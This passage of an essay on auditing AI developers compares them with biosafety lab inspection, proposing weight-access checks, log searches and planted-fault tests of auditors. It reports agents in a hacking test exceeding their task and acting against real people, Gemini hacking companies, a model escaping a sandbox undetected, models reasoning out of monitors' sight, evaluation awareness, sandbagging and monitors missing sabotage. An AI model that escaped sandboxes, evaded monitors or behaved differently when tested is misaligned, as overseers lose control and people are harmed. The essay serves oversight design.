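Testing models also requires specialists, who are scarce. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of the work on access controls and monitoring, and that auditing governance requires even less AI expertise. A regulator could reserve its specialists for testing models, provided somebody on the team understands how the parts fit together.

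Testing an AI system can itself be dangerous, whereas a laboratory inspector who counts vials or reads a staff training log runs no comparable risk. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing by October.

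### Weights that nobody can count

Laboratories keep inventories of their select agents, so a missing vial can reveal a loss. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An inventory can also miss the theft of a pathogen, because a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more. But growing a dangerous pathogen takes skill and a suitable laboratory, while anyone with enough computing power can run a copied model.

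An auditor therefore has to check who can access the weights and whether the company would notice a large data transfer. A theft that leaves the inventory unchanged may still appear in the network logs, if the company keeps them where the thief can't alter them.

### Searching the past and repeating tests

At Dugway, the army could retest only the anthrax lots still in stock. But if an AI developer keeps complete logs, an auditor who learns of a new kind of fault can search years of past activity for it, even if nobody recognised or reported the fault at the time.

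Logs of actions don't fully explain why a model did something. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

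AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computer environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring actions still helps.

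Because tests of a model are easy to repeat, an auditor can also check for the effects of evaluation awareness. An auditor can run the same task a hundred times, then remove clues that it is a test and run it a hundred times more. If the model takes forbidden actions in 2% of the first runs and 12% of the second, the clues probably affected its behaviour. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also suppress the signals associated with test awareness, whereas an inspector can't remove laboratory staff's awareness that she is present.

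### A handful of companies

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could watch them continuously. The 62 inspector positions that the CDC and APHIS had in 2017 would be enough to assign 12 inspectors to each of five AI developers. The inspectors might become too friendly with the companies, since factory auditors recorded fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. Rotating some of the inspectors would be a reasonable precaution.

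The small number of AI developers makes it harder for a regulator to estimate how common serious failures are. Even if five developers all had perfect audits, the results would be compatible with almost half of such companies having a serious fault, as they were for five clean laboratory inspections. The Select Agent Program can at least compare 230 entities. An AI regulator would need to learn from smaller events, including near misses, and from deliberate tests of its auditors.

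Several such events became public in 2026. Besides the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Near misses can expose weak safeguards before a disaster, but the number recorded depends on how often they are reported, as with laboratory accidents. A regulator would also need a broader reporting rule than the European code's to count them.

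### Testing auditors with planted faults

A planted-fault test avoids the reporting problem. Someone independent of both the auditor and the company hides a known number of harmless faults, and the auditor does a normal audit without knowing what they are. The share of these faults the auditor finds is a direct estimate of the detection rate.

Suppose the state hides 40 faults at a developer, with the help of two employees who tell nobody else:

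| Planted fault | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paperwork, such as a missing approval | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Gaps in system logs | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Hidden behaviour trained into a test model | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The overall detection rate is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. Suppose the auditor also finds 13 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the company had about 20 genuine faults (13 ÷ 0.65), and the auditor missed about seven. This is the capture-recapture calculation with planted faults in place of tagged animals. The regulator knows how many faults it planted, so it doesn't need a second list.

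The auditor's average detection rate hides a large difference between types of fault. If nine of the 13 genuine faults the auditor found were in paperwork, three in logs and one in a model's behaviour, the separate rates imply about 23 faults in all, with roughly one missed in paperwork, two in logs and seven in behaviour. The last figure is very uncertain because the auditor found only one of the eight faults planted in behaviour, but the regulator could use it to decide where to plant more next time.

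Researchers have already done similar tests of individual methods. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Jordan Taylor, who worked on AISI's oversight report, personally thinks researchers can usually find hidden goals that someone deliberately built into a model, if the model is aware of them. Taylor also warns that oversight may become harder as models become more capable.

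Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in another AISI study, the same monitor missed at most 0.5% of sabotage attempts prepared in the standard way and 23% of better-prepared ones. Whoever plants the faults should therefore include some designed by skilled attackers, and publish results for easy and difficult faults separately. They must also keep a list of the faults and remove every one afterwards, or the test could leave the company less secure.

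### Whether the laboratory record still applies

One could object that these differences make laboratory inspection a poor guide to auditing AI developers. Inspection records cover physical materials that don't behave differently when tested, in rooms that change slowly, under rules that took decades to develop. If the main danger is a model that behaves well only during tests, knowing how often inspectors find a faulty filter is of little use to AI auditors.

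Most of the laboratory failures, such as the unreported infection at Texas A&M and the unclaimed smallpox boxes at NIH, were organisational. Of the eight cases, only the Chicago plague death seems to have resulted mainly from a biological surprise.

AI developers can fail in the same ways. Google's delay in confirming the Gemini incident was not a technical problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* relays an analysis of who holds authority inside these companies. The analysis found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but no publicly named role that can withdraw the model. Someone may hold that authority privately, but an outsider can't check. The list of seven inspection failures remains useful for questions like these.

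The reply works less well for tests of the models themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor may therefore share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. Laboratory records can't show how often that happens, because laboratories don't use one pathogen to monitor another.
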